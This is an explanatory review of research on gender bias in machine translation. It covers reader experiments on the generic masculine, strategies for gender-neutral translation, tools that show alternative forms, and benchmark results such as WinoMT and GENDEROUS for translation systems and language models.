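The argument is even weaker for translation into English, because "they" and "he or she" have partly replaced the generic "he". Even in the 1980s, few readers took it as neutral. *Some grammatical rules are more difficult than others* (Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues, 2009) describes a study in which Hyde asked American students to write a story about a child introduced with a generic "he" ("When a kid goes to school, he often feels excited on the first day"). Of the college students, 84% knew the rule that "he" can refer to anyone, but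 only 21% of their stories were about a girl.

### What readers take a generic masculine to mean

*Generically intended, but specifically interpreted* (Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues, 2008) reports the best-known experiment on whether readers of French or German understand masculine nouns as neutral. Participants read a sentence about a group, such as "The spies came out of the meeting room". A second sentence then mentioned some of the men or some of the women in the group, and participants decided whether it was a sensible continuation. Earlier questionnaires had shown that people associated 12 of the 36 group names with men, 12 with women and 12 with neither. French speakers, for instance, had estimated that 74% of engineers and 30% of nurses were men.

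In English, where the nouns have no gender, the answers followed these stereotypes. In French and German, where all the nouns were masculine, participants accepted continuations about men more often than continuations about women. They did so to the same extent for all three kinds of group, so the masculine form outweighed even the association of nurses with women.

Telling people that the masculine is generic doesn't seem to do much to stop them from reading it as male. In their language index, Gygax and colleagues describe French experiments in which people had trouble accepting that someone's sister could belong to a group of "musiciens", even after being told to read the masculine as generic. The University of Würzburg's *Mitgemeint gleich mitgedacht* (2024) reports a similar result for German: a reminder that all genders are meant does not remove the emphasis on men.

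*Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries* (Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues, 2024) is the best source for the size of the effect. Twelve laboratories in Austria, Germany and Switzerland repeated a 2001 experiment that had only 90 participants. They asked 2,697 people to name three politicians, three singers and so on, and counted the women named. They randomly varied the wording between participants, using the masculine "Politiker", the pair "Politikerinnen und Politiker", the form "PolitikerInnen" with a capital I, or a version with an asterisk. A control group saw a neutral wording.

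Of the 12 names people gave, about 2.5 were women's after the masculine form, 3.6 after the pair form and 5.5 after the capital-I form. Across all the laboratories combined, the masculine differed from the other two forms by 0.84 standard deviations, compared with 0.59 in the original study. *Ladies First or Ladies Last*, a smaller replication with 344 participants, found effects between 0.71 and 1.12.

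These numbers overstate the effect of the masculine form itself. Some participants took the capital I to mean women only, and with the pair alone the difference is 0.51. More importantly, the alternatives mention women explicitly, so they may bring women to mind as well as avoid a push toward men. The comparison with the neutral wording is more relevant, and it shows a much smaller gap, with people naming 19% more women than after the masculine. Most of the lean toward men was present even without a masculine noun.

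When Brohmer and colleagues excluded 127 people who thought the instructions asked for only men or only women, the gap between the masculine and neutral wordings was no longer statistically significant. But this exclusion removed some of the people who had not read the masculine as generic. In the masculine group, 12% of participants named no women, compared with about 2% in the neutral group.

Storme (2026), in *Experimental investigations around gender-fair language*, tested whether masculine nouns make readers think of men only because the writer could have used a feminine form and didn't. The experiment used French nouns whose grammatical gender is fixed, such as "vedette" (star), which is always feminine, and "talent", which is always masculine. Sixty participants read sentences in which a star or a talent had been invited to chair a jury, and guessed the person's gender on a scale from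 1 (certainly a man) to 7 (certainly a woman). Across 14 such pairs, masculine nouns produced more male guesses than feminine ones. Guesses leaned toward men for the masculine nouns but did not lean toward women for the feminine nouns.

In two further experiments with 108 participants each, Storme and colleagues added a word that agreed with the noun, such as a participle. The extra word widened the gap between masculine and feminine nouns by roughly a third to a half in writing and by about a fifth in speech. They tested only one extra word and only nouns of this unusual type. If the result holds more generally, it matters for translation, because a sentence like "El doctor está cansado" (the doctor is tired) marks the gender three times.

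Some linguists dispute what such experiments show. According to Worldcrunch's *A cold German takedown of gender inclusive language*, Gisela Zifonun and Ewa Trutkowski object that the experiments test words in one or a few contexts, sometimes outside ordinary sentences. Franz Rainer considers the bias usually small. The twelve-laboratory study partly supports him, at least for the comparison with a neutral wording. That study concerns celebrities, however, and Brohmer and colleagues caution that people may think of doctors or engineers differently because they know some personally.

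These experiments all studied readers, so they can't show why a system wrote "el doctor". The generic masculine remains a good explanation for many masculine forms, especially plurals. But the experiments do show that a masculine form can be correct and still make readers somewhat more likely to picture a man.

### Telling the explanations apart

Every explanation predicts a masculine form for "engineer", but only the generic masculine predicts one for "nurse", so "nurse" is a good test of that explanation and "engineer" is a poor one. Neither word can distinguish missing context from the claim that embeddings amplify stereotypes, because both explanations predict stereotyped output that is more skewed than the training text.

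A rare occupation might help distinguish between a system that defaults to the most common form and one whose embeddings spread stereotypes. In the perfusionist example, the text mentions as many women as men, so defaulting to the most common form would favor neither gender. But if embeddings carry over the masculine lean of "surgeon", the system should translate "perfusionist" as masculine.

Sentences with a clear gender cue also help tell the explanations apart, though less than one might expect. The four-step version of the embedding claim covers only sentences without a cue. In a stronger version, the occupation can outweigh a word like "her". But a system that misses the cue and defaults to the most common form makes the same mistake, so the error alone doesn't show that the embeddings caused it.

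| Explanation | "Nurse", no cue | "Engineer", no cue | Clear cue, as in "The engineer finished her shift" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Feminine, more often than in the training text | Masculine, more often than in the training text | Feminine, unless the system misses the cue and falls back on the masculine |
| Skewed text | Feminine, about as often as in the training text | Masculine, about as often as in the training text | Feminine, as in the human translations it learned from |
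| Generic masculine | Masculine | Masculine | Feminine, because the person's gender is known |
| Embeddings amplify stereotypes | Feminine, more often than in the training text | Masculine, more often than in the training text | Feminine, or masculine if the occupation outweighs the cue |

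## Whether the translator really has to choose a gender

A translator can sometimes avoid choosing a gender by using a different noun or arranging the sentence so that nothing in it shows gender. Spanish grammar does require a choice if "The doctor finished early" is translated using "doctor" or "doctora" with an article. The explanations so far assume that a system has to use one of these two words, including the popular explanation, which first claims that the target language requires a gender.

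Many sentences don't require the translator to choose a gender, even in a language with grammatical gender. *EuroGEST* (2025), a test of stereotypes in language models, gives two Italian examples. "I started my own company when I was 18" becomes "Ho fondato la mia azienda quando avevo 18 anni", whoever is speaking. "I gave up easily" becomes "Mi sono arreso facilmente" for a man and "Mi sono arresa facilmente" for a woman. The participle agrees with the speaker in the second example because the verb forms its past tense with "essere" (to be), whereas the verb in the first uses "avere" (to have).

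### Five ways around the choice

When the obvious translation does show gender, translators have five main ways to avoid it.

| Method | Spanish example | Example in another language | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word with one form for both genders | "artista" (artist), "fuerte" (strong) | Czech "absurdní" (absurd) | An article or another word may still show gender |
| A collective noun | "la comunidad científica" (the scientific community) for "scientists" | Italian "tutta la cittadinanza" (the whole citizenry) for "citizens" | It needs a group |
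| Rephrasing | "quienes reciben pensiones" (those who receive pensions) | German "die Menschen in Rente" (people in retirement) | Length, and sometimes a change of meaning |
| Paired forms | "profesores y profesoras" | German "Politikerinnen und Politiker" | Repetition, and no mention of non-binary people |
| New endings or pronouns | "maestres", "maestr@s" (teachers) | French "iel" for "he" or "she" | Many readers find them unfamiliar or reject them |

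Spanish "artista" has the same form for men and women, but the article in "the artist" still marks gender, as in "el artista" or "la artista". Ondoño-Soler and Forcada mention women doctors who call themselves "la médico", with a masculine noun and a feminine article.

Dropping the article can avoid the choice of gender, but it may change the meaning. For *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) had professional translators write gender-neutral versions of sentences from the European Parliament. One sentence begins "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law", and the existing Spanish translation had "Los pensionistas", with a masculine article. One translator changed this to "Hay pensionistas que están a favor" (there are pensioners who are in favour), which is neutral but makes a weaker claim because it no longer refers to pensioners in general. Another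 wrote "Las personas pensionistas" (pensioned people), which adds a word but keeps the meaning. The feminine article doesn't indicate the pensioners' gender, since "persona" is a feminine noun for people of any gender, as "sentinelle" is in French.

Collective nouns can make it unclear who did something. In a sentence about a single European commissioner, one Spanish translator replaced "el Comisario" with "la representación de la Comisión" (the Commission's representation), which could mean a whole delegation. The English text used "he", so a neutral wording was unnecessary.

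Paired forms get longer with every word that has to agree, as in "el doctor cansado o la doctora cansada" (the tired doctor). Ondoño-Soler and Forcada found so few pairs in their system's training text that they left them out of the analysis, which suggests that the system had little chance to learn them. New endings are even rarer in most text, and their official standing varies by language. Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues note in *What about em?* (2023) that the French dictionary *Le Robert* had recently added the neutral pronoun "iel", while no institution had recognised one in German or Italian.

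"The doctor finished early" is harder to translate without choosing a gender than the sentence about pensioners, because it concerns one particular person with a specific job. "El personal médico terminó temprano" (the medical staff finished early) turns the doctor into a group. If an earlier sentence has already introduced the doctor, "Terminó temprano" is enough, since Spanish can leave out the subject, but this drops the word "doctor". "El doctor o la doctora terminó temprano" is correct but sounds like a legal form. "Le doctore terminó temprano" uses a new neutral article and ending. The translator therefore has to choose a gender only when the translation must keep the job title, the singular and the standard forms, and can't give both forms. Translators of novels are often in that position, as with the cook in *Rebecca*, and so is anyone translating a label with room for one word.

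### How far neutral wording reaches

The best evidence that neutral wording is often possible comes from GeNTE, a set of 1,500 English sentences from the European Parliament. Half of the sentences don't indicate the gender of the people in them, and the other half contain a cue such as "Mr" or "her". Each has a gendered Italian translation and a neutral one by a professional translator. *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024) reports that the set was built so that every gender-ambiguous person in it could have a neutral translation. Savoldi and colleagues extended it to Spanish, German and Greek as mGeNTE, which has 6,000 entries.

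The translators found ways to avoid marking gender in four languages with grammatical gender, but parliamentary speeches are well suited to this. *GFG* (2024), which describes a set of tests for Italian, points out that neutral language is most accepted in formal institutional writing. The ambiguous half of mGeNTE is also full of plurals like "citizens" and "colleagues", which are easier to rephrase than a singular noun like "doctor". mGeNTE is therefore not evidence of how often a good neutral version exists in novels, subtitles or text messages.

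When three of the translators worked on the same sentence, they produced identical neutral wording in only 11% of cases in Spanish, 9% in German, 15% in Greek and 13.5% in Italian. This variety may itself push systems toward the masculine. Suppose 60 of 100 translators would avoid gender in a sentence but divide equally among six wordings, while the other 40 all write the same masculine version. Each neutral wording then has a probability of 10% and the masculine version has 40%, so a system that outputs the single most likely translation produces the masculine, although most translators avoided it. The calculation is less clean in practice, because a system picks one token at a time and several neutral versions may share an opening such as "Las personas".

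### How often the English leaves gender open

A translator only needs these methods if the source doesn't settle the gender. In Ondoño-Soler and Forcada's test, 16 translators judged Spanish sentences with the gender reversed. The share of sentences that leave the gender open ranges from 12% to 80%, depending on how many translators have to accept the reversal. It is 47% if three quarters must accept it and 22% if nine tenths must. The translators agreed so little with each other that any one cut-off is hard to defend.

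The question was lenient, because a translator could accept a gender that was possible but unlikely. The participants didn't know the researchers had reversed anything, which at least kept them from guessing the test's purpose. The sentences covered only five occupations, so they give little idea of how often the problem comes up in ordinary text.

The test also offered no third option. A translator could have written "la comunidad científica", which is ordinary Spanish, instead of "los científicos" or "las científicas". A Spanish translation can therefore leave the gender open when the English sentence does.

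### What systems do with the options

Systems seldom leave the gender open. In *Assumed Identities*, Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) had six systems translate 9,805 short English texts into French and Greek. Each text mentioned a job without giving the person's gender. On average, the systems kept the gender open in fewer than 15% of cases, and the researchers left those cases out of GRAPE, their measure of bias. Some of these translations were probably neutral only by accident, since French "l'architecte" is the same for a man and a woman.

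To separate accident from intention, one has to compare sentences that need a neutral translation with similar sentences that don't. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, did this at Canada's National Research Council with 21 systems from the 2024 WMT competition, translating into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic. One of their examples is "'You're stubborn', I said to him", where "him" settles the gender of the stubborn person. In "'I'm stubborn', I said to him", the stubborn person is the speaker, whose gender is unknown. They then calculated

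neutral response = share of neutral translations when the gender is unknown − share when it is known

When the gender was known, 39% of adjectives in Spanish were gender-neutral, and 19% in Czech and Icelandic, mostly because the systems happened to use an adjective with the same form for men and women. When "I" or "you" left the gender open, these shares changed by at most three percentage points in any system or language. Most systems used the masculine more often instead.

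English "they" for one person is a clearer signal, because the writer has chosen to avoid "he" and "she". Five combinations of system and language responded to it, all in Czech or Icelandic and none in Spanish. Claude 3.5 in Icelandic responded most strongly. Its neutral share rose from 22% to 40%, mainly through bracketed endings that show the masculine and feminine together. The other four rose by seven or eight points, which is only 13 or 14 of the 176 ambiguous adjectives in this part of the test.

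Dawkins and colleagues also added stereotypically gendered adverbs, such as "gently" or "brusquely", to describe how an unidentified speaker spoke. For one commercial system translating into Spanish, stereotypically feminine adverbs raised the share of feminine adjectives from 16% to 36%, while the masculine share fell and the neutral share stayed at 36%. The researchers infer that systems choose an adjective before choosing its gender. If so, stereotypes affect the translation only after a system has picked a word that needs a gender, and they can't explain why it picked that word.

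### Asking language models for neutral translations

Most of the systems in these tests were not instructed to be neutral. Savoldi and colleagues gave such an instruction to five open-weight language models released in 2024 and tested them on mGeNTE. They prompted each model to label the English sentence as gendered or neutral, then translate it accordingly. The prompt included four worked examples, and some versions added guidelines that recommended collective nouns and rephrasing and ruled out paired forms and new endings.

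The models labelled sentences accurately, with an average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, between 0.88 and 0.94 out of 1. They were also reliable when the English contained a gender cue. But they often labelled a sentence neutral and then wrote a gendered translation, and for many combinations of model and language this happened more than half the time. Italian and Greek had the fewest correct neutral translations. The largest model, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, did best overall, and fuller prompts helped the larger models most.

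To find out why, the researchers estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to Qwen's answers. The task instructions contributed most to the label, and the English sentence contributed surprisingly little unless it contained a word like "he" or "her". The model apparently relied on such words and defaulted to "neutral" without them. The label "neutral" then contributed about as much to gendered translations as to neutral ones, so it did little to keep the translation neutral. This analysis covers one model and measures contributions across whole translations, although only a few words in them show gender.

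GPT-4o judged the translations and agreed with human annotators on 92% of a sample of 1,000. It applied a strict standard, counting a translation as neutral only if it was neutral about every person in it. It also counted a generic masculine such as "I pensionati" (the pensioners) as a failure, although the original human translators had used that form. Someone who accepts the generic masculine would see many of these failures as normal Italian.

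*Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) reports hand-checked results for four models, including two from the Llama family. On GeNTE and a second set of Italian texts, 40% of the outputs were fully neutral and 38% fully gendered. The larger models tended to repeat one solution, adding "persona" each time. In one task, 40% of the new endings were attached to unrelated words or to words that were already neutral.

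Machine translation can also get singular "they" wrong in ways unrelated to masculine or feminine forms. Lauscher and colleagues tested Google Translate, Bing and DeepL in 2023 and found that only half of the Italian translations of sentences with "they" were grammatical. Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem (2026), in the proceedings of the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies*, looked at Dutch subtitles for a non-binary character in the series *Sex Education*. The professional subtitles used the newer neutral pronouns "hen" or "die" in 16 of the 19 cases where "they" was the subject, and avoided a pronoun in the other three. The translation system ModernMT used the plural "ze" or "zij" all 19 times, so the character seemed to be several people. Among the three versions shown, viewers considered the machine's pronouns the least suitable.

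Prompting works better with the well-known chatbots, at least in the informal trials that Dawkins and colleagues ran in 2025. When simply told to translate, both ChatGPT and Claude 3.7 used the masculine. When told to think about gender, they offered a masculine and a feminine version, and they produced neutral versions only when reminded that gender isn't binary. ChatGPT then replaced "muscular" with a phrase meaning "having muscles", and when asked for a neutral Spanish synonym, it suggested "fuerte". A user has to know about the problem to ask such questions. The models in all these tests are also at least one generation old, and newer ones may follow an instruction to be neutral more consistently.

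### Showing both forms

A program can also leave the choice to the user. In 2018, Google Translate began showing masculine and feminine versions side by side for a limited set of languages. When Dawkins and colleagues tried it in 2025, it tended to offer both versions for Spanish but only the masculine for Icelandic. It never offered a neutral version.

Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, a study from Apple, explain that offering just two versions of a whole sentence can leave out some combinations of genders. "The secretary was angry with the boss" mentions two people of unknown gender. A program that offers two versions can make both of them men or both of them women, but the secretary may be a woman and the boss a man. With two options for each person, n people require 2ⁿ translations, which means four for two people, 32 for five,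 and 1,024 for the ten people that a page of meeting minutes could easily mention.

The Apple system avoids writing them all out. It produces one translation with slots, which one could write as

{El secretario / La secretaria} estaba {enojado / enojada} con {el jefe / la jefa}

Choosing the gender of each of the three slots independently would give eight sentences, half of them ungrammatical, such as "El secretario estaba enojada con el jefe". The system therefore links each slot to a person in the English sentence. "El secretario" and "enojado" both refer to the secretary, so they change together, leaving the four correct versions. A user who has to specify the gender of ten people makes ten choices instead of picking from a list of 1,024 sentences.

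To produce the slots, the model learns to write a marker, the masculine form, a second marker, the feminine form and a closing marker. To link them, the researchers train one part of the model's attention, called a head, to point from each slot to the right English word. The training penalty becomes

L = L_translation − (λ/k) × [log P₁ + … + log P_k]

Here k is the number of slots, and P₁ is the attention weight that the head gives to the correct English word for the first slot. A weight of 1 adds no penalty because its logarithm is 0, while a weight of 0.1 adds a large one. The factor λ sets how much the links count compared with the translation.

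Ordinary training text has no slots for masculine and feminine alternatives, so the researchers added them automatically. One model finds the people in the English sentence whose gender is unknown. A second model rewrites the human translation twice, once with all of these people masculine and once with all of them feminine. The program makes a slot wherever the two versions differ, and a third model links each slot to a person.

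For Spanish, the finished system offered alternatives in 92% of the test sentences that needed them, and 94% of the sentences for which it offered them needed them. (A sentence like "She is a boss" should get only "Ella es una jefa".) Its slots matched the human ones less well. 62% of the system's slots were correct, and it produced 66% of the human slots. Part of the mismatch probably comes from different but valid word choices, because matches were much more frequent (88% and 93%) when the program only had to add slots to a finished human translation. The system did worse in Russian, where it offered 77% of the necessary alternatives and got fewer than half of the slots right. On a general translation test, the new system scored the same as an ordinary one for Spanish and German, and slightly worse for the other four languages.

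Fairslator instead looks for ambiguities in the source, asks the user about them and rewrites the translation according to the answers. It works with any translation system. Its developer, Měchura (2026), describes the current version as a proof of concept, and it covers translation from English into German, French, Czech and Irish. A planned open-source version would let other people add languages. Měchura also lists Google, Microsoft, DeepL, Amazon and Apple as companies whose products can now rewrite a translation for gender or form of address, though the DeepL and Amazon features deal with formality, such as the difference between German "du" and "Sie", rather than gender.

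Most of these tools offer only a masculine and a feminine version. Garg and colleagues say their method could also handle neutral forms, given suitable data. Lauscher and colleagues surveyed 49 people about how translation systems should treat their pronouns and found no consensus, so they recommend settings that each person can adjust.

Showing alternatives works only if someone is there to choose between them and, as Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues point out, only where a program can display more than one output. Subtitles, a translated web page or a voice on the phone normally allow only one. Garg and colleagues faced the same limit when they measured general translation quality, which requires a single text. For each slot, their program kept the form to which the model gave the higher probability, so the gender again depended on the model.

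## Whether systems follow the sentence, a stereotype or a masculine default

A system that gives only one translation can choose a person's gender based on a cue in the sentence, a stereotype about the occupation, or a general tendency toward the masculine. "El doctor" could come from any of the three, so researchers use sentences where they lead to different translations, such as one about a female mechanic. Translating a female mechanic as masculine is an error, but if the sentence doesn't indicate the mechanic's gender, the masculine is acceptable in any one sentence and a bias shows up only across many.

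### The WinoMT test

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, one of the most widely used tests. Its 3,888 English sentences come from two earlier collections. Most mention two people by their jobs and then refer to one of them with a pronoun. In "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen", "she" refers to the baker, so the baker is a woman. The pronoun is masculine in 1,826 sentences, feminine in 1,822 and neutral in the other 240, which contain no gender cue. People agree about 95% of the time on whom the pronoun refers to in sentences like these.

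Scoring is automatic and needs no human translation for comparison. One program finds the word in the translation that corresponds to "baker", and another determines that word's gender from its form and article. In 2019, Google Translate produced "el panadero" (masculine) in Spanish and then referred to the same baker as "ella" (she). The pronoun was right, but WinoMT counts the sentence as an error because it scores the noun.

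Besides accuracy, the test measures two gaps:

ΔG = F1 for men − F1 for women

ΔS = F1 for stereotyped cases − F1 for counter-stereotyped cases

A case is stereotyped if the person's gender is the more common one for that job in US labour statistics, as with a female nurse, and counter-stereotyped if it is the less common one. Jobs done mostly by men are called male-typed below, and those done mostly by women female-typed. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A system that always uses the masculine gets the gender right for every man, so its recall for men is 100%, but only half of its masculine forms are correct, so its precision is 50%. Its F1 is 67% for men and 0% for women, so ΔG is 67. It does equally well on stereotyped and counter-stereotyped cases, so ΔS is 0.

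The first four rows of this table are calculations for imaginary systems, leaving out the neutral sentences. The others are results from 2019.

| System | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every cue | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Always uses the masculine | 50% | 67 | 0 |
| Always follows the stereotype | 50% | 0 | 100 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| SYSTRAN, Arabic | 47.0% | 49.4 | 5.3 |
| Amazon, Hebrew | 50.5% | 10.3 | 47.3 |
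| Google, Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Microsoft, German | 74.1% | 0.0 | 30.2 |

Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems translating into eight languages, and accuracy ranged from 29% to 74%. Systems with an accuracy of about 50% could behave very differently. SYSTRAN's Arabic looked mostly like a masculine default and Amazon's Hebrew mostly like stereotyping, while Google's Spanish combined the two. In every case, the systems were more accurate when a person's gender matched the stereotype for their job (a positive ΔS). They also did better on men than on women (a positive ΔG) in every case except Microsoft's German.

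They also tried adding "pretty" before each woman's job and "handsome" before each man's. This raised Google's accuracy from 53% to 64% in Spanish and from 38% to 49% in Russian. Google translated "the pretty baker" as "la panadera bonita", although "she" alone had not been enough to produce the feminine form. The pronouns already gave each person's gender, so the system was responding to stereotyped adjectives where it had missed the pronouns.

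The automatic scoring is imperfect but usable. It matched native speakers' judgments on 87% of a large sample, and the speakers agreed with each other on 90%. Some errors come from the languages themselves. For instance, according to the researchers, Spanish "sastre" (tailor) had no feminine form. In the proceedings of the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies*, Manna, Rescigno and Vanmassenhove compared this scoring with a language model, Qwen3-8B, on Italian translations. The two methods matched human annotations about equally often, but the older one often failed to find any gender, while the language model tended to assign a gender to phrases that had none.

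### Swapping "he" and "she"

A correct answer in WinoMT doesn't prove that a system used the pronoun. If it translates a female librarian as "la bibliotecaria", it may simply treat all librarians as women. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, therefore scored sentences in pairs that differ only in the pronoun:

- The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books.
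- The same sentence with "he".

The system succeeds on a pair only if it writes "la bibliotecaria" for the first sentence and "il bibliotecario" for the second. The share of successful pairs is called minimal pair accuracy. A system that always used the masculine, or always followed the stereotype, would score 0%. Tossing a coin for each sentence would give 25%.

The 2025 study tested three dedicated translation models on English-to-Italian translation. Manna and colleagues added three language models in 2026. Llama 2 is a general-purpose model, and TowerBase is Llama 2 with further training on text that includes translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which is training on examples of instructions and good responses, here for translation tasks. The middle columns of the table show how often the noun had the right gender for each combination of pronoun and job.

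| Model | "He", male-typed job | "She", female-typed job | "He", female-typed job | "She", male-typed job | Minimal pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 77.3% | 34.1% | 59.1% | 9.2% | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 | 87.4% | 62.5% | 70.4% | 24.2% | 30.2% |
| mBART | 92.2% | 61.0% | 71.9% | 35.9% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 | 90.2% | 39.5% | 70.2% | 9.9% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 88.5% | 41.9% | 64.7% | 8.4% | 12.3% |
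| TowerInstruct | 86.5% | 65.4% | 58.4% | 40.9% | 36.7% |

Female-typed jobs, such as housekeeper, are the most informative because the stereotype favors the feminine form while the masculine default favors the masculine one. In five of the six models, men in these jobs get the right form more often than women, which suggests that the default is the stronger influence. Llama 2 is correct for 70% of the men and only 40% of the women. Stereotypes still matter, since its accuracy for women drops to 10% in male-typed jobs. None of the three models in the 2025 study produced "la meccanica" for a female mechanic.

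Llama 2 does worse on pairs than a coin toss would because its default is so consistent. Its ordinary WinoMT accuracy, 48.9%, is also barely better than the 47% that a system would get by always using the masculine. (The published figures add up only if the 240 neutral sentences count as errors, so even a perfect system would score just 94%.)

Further training on translation data made almost no difference, but instruction tuning raised minimal pair accuracy from 12.3% to 36.7%. Across all of WinoMT, accuracy for women rose from 23% to 52%, while accuracy for men fell from 78% to 73%. Part of the improvement therefore comes from using feminine forms more often in general, but that alone can't raise minimal pair accuracy so much, because each pair also requires a masculine form in the right place. TowerInstruct's successes were also evenly divided between male-typed and female-typed jobs, whereas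 about three quarters of Llama 2's involved female-typed jobs.

It is unclear why instruction tuning helped. Manna and colleagues measured how much attention the models gave to "she" or "her" while producing the Italian noun. In one part of the fifteenth layer, the average weight was 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of the increase came with TowerBase's further training on translation data, which had hardly changed the output. TowerBase may have had more information about the pronoun than it used. However, the measurements cover only successful pairs, and a high attention weight doesn't prove that the pronoun caused the choice.

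These three language models each have 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so they are small and old by current standards. The older and smaller mBART did slightly better than TowerInstruct on minimal pairs, which suggests that being a language model is no advantage in itself.

### Cues that can't refer to anyone else

Xu and Mendes (2026), in *Gender Bias Evaluation in English-Portuguese Automated Translation Outputs*, tested better-known systems on 120 counter-stereotyped WinoMT sentences and scored the translations by hand. Google Translate gave the noun the right gender in 67.5% of sentences, DeepL in 58%, GPT-4o in 55% and DeepSeek-V3 in 52%. Half of the people in the sentences were women, but DeepSeek-V3 used the masculine for 75% of all the people, men and women. GPT-4o used it for 47%, so its mistakes went in both directions, which fits stereotyping without a masculine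 default.

DeepSeek-V3 also translated the pronoun's gender correctly in 116 of the 120 sentences, but the noun's gender in only 62. One possible reason is that it linked the pronoun to the wrong person. In "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because she won the lottery", Xu and Mendes take "she" to be the mechanic. A translation with a male mechanic and a female clerk makes sense if the clerk won, but WinoMT counts it as a gender error.

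Renduchintala and Williams (2022), in *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender*, ruled out confusion between people by using sentences with only one person, such as "My nurse is a good father". They generated up to 1.8 million of these sentences and tested four models from English into 20 languages. Accuracy never exceeded 74%. The largest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, got 63% of the Spanish nouns right and 20% wrong, and the scoring program couldn't determine the gender of the remaining 17%. Placing the gender cue, such as "father", before or after the job made no noticeable difference.

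The errors were again uneven, with accuracy falling more for women than for men in all 20 languages when the job went against the stereotype. In German, the largest model was 13 percentage points less accurate for men in female-typed jobs than for men in male-typed jobs, and 31 points less accurate for women in male-typed jobs than for women in female-typed jobs. Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica (2026) also report that the bias of OPUS-MT and mBART in Ukrainian was strongest for women in male-typed jobs.

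Renduchintala and Williams also invented job names like "farper" and "plumbervist", which should have no stereotype. Accuracy was still higher for men than for women, which is good evidence for a masculine default separate from job stereotypes. But the invented names weren't entirely neutral. "Nurson" had the highest accuracy with feminine cues and the lowest with masculine ones, apparently because part of the word resembles "nurse".

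The newest systems sometimes made such errors too in 2025. That September, Manna and colleagues had ChatGPT translate "The farmer offered apples to the housekeeper because she had too many of them" into Italian, and it wrote "il contadino", a male farmer. Two published examples are too few to estimate an error rate, and the most recent models with measured rates, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, date from 2024. Current models are probably better at working out whom a pronoun refers to, so their rates may be considerably lower.

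### Choices without a cue

Better use of cues can't help when there are none. To measure what models do then, Manna and colleagues replaced "he" and "she" in WinoMT with "they". They call the masculine share of the resulting nouns Prior Bias, leaving out nouns whose gender the scoring program couldn't detect:

Prior Bias = masculine nouns / (masculine nouns + feminine nouns)

Llama 2 made 85.3% of the jobs masculine, TowerBase 85.6% and TowerInstruct 75.2%. A model that only followed stereotypes would make around 50% masculine, because roughly half of the jobs are female-typed. Even if Llama 2 had made every male-typed job masculine, it would still have had to make about 70% of the female-typed ones masculine to reach 85.3%. For TowerInstruct, the equivalent figure is about 50%.

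The word "they" complicates this measure because it can refer to both people in the sentence or signal that someone is non-binary. *GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025) avoids this by using sentences with one person and no pronoun, such as "The assistant finished the work". It covers 30 jobs, of which ten are male-typed, ten female-typed and ten fairly balanced, and adds adjectives to make 480 sentences. DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4o and a smaller language model, EuroLLM, translated them into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch.

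The Dutch translations were mostly neutral because Dutch uses one word for both genders in most occupations. In the other three languages, the systems made male-typed and balanced jobs masculine about 90% of the time, and most of the rest were errors. The balanced jobs matter most because the systems treated them like male-typed jobs even though no stereotype favours men in them.

Only the female-typed jobs varied much. Across the three languages, about 71% of all translations were masculine, which implies that roughly a third of the translations for female-typed jobs were masculine. "Cleaner", "receptionist" and "secretary" were translated as masculine less often than "assistant". Adjectives also had some effect, and "pleasant" and "shy" made a masculine translation less likely.

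Xu and Mendes's sentences also include a second person whose gender is not specified, such as the clerk in the mechanic example. Their counts give the following shares for 60 male-typed and 60 female-typed jobs.

| System | Male-typed jobs made masculine | Female-typed jobs made feminine |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 100% | 77% |
| DeepL | 98% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 68% |

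Stereotypes look stronger here than in the Italian results, since all four systems made most female-typed jobs feminine. But the pronoun may be partly responsible. A system that wrongly linked "she" to the clerk would also make the clerk feminine, and that would count as a stereotyped choice. The sentences without pronouns in *GENDEROUS* test for stereotypes without this problem.

*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) covers the newest systems tested without gender cues. It adapts WinoMT into Basque, whose pronouns don't show gender, so the cue disappears. Fifteen systems translated the resulting 1,827 sentences into Spanish, and all but one also translated them into French. All 15, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google Translate, favoured masculine forms.

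They did so even for many female-typed jobs, including receptionist, cashier and hairdresser. The most extreme case was housekeeper, although women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were among the systems that leaned furthest toward the masculine for this job, and GPT-5 was among those that leaned less. Nurse was the only occupation for which several systems consistently chose mostly feminine forms.

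The source language may explain part of the difference from *GENDEROUS*, where only about a third of the translations for female-typed jobs were masculine. English "housekeeper" often becomes "ama de llaves" in Spanish, traditionally a woman's title, while the Basque word may lead to a different noun. So a stereotype can depend on the word a system chooses for a job as well as on the job.

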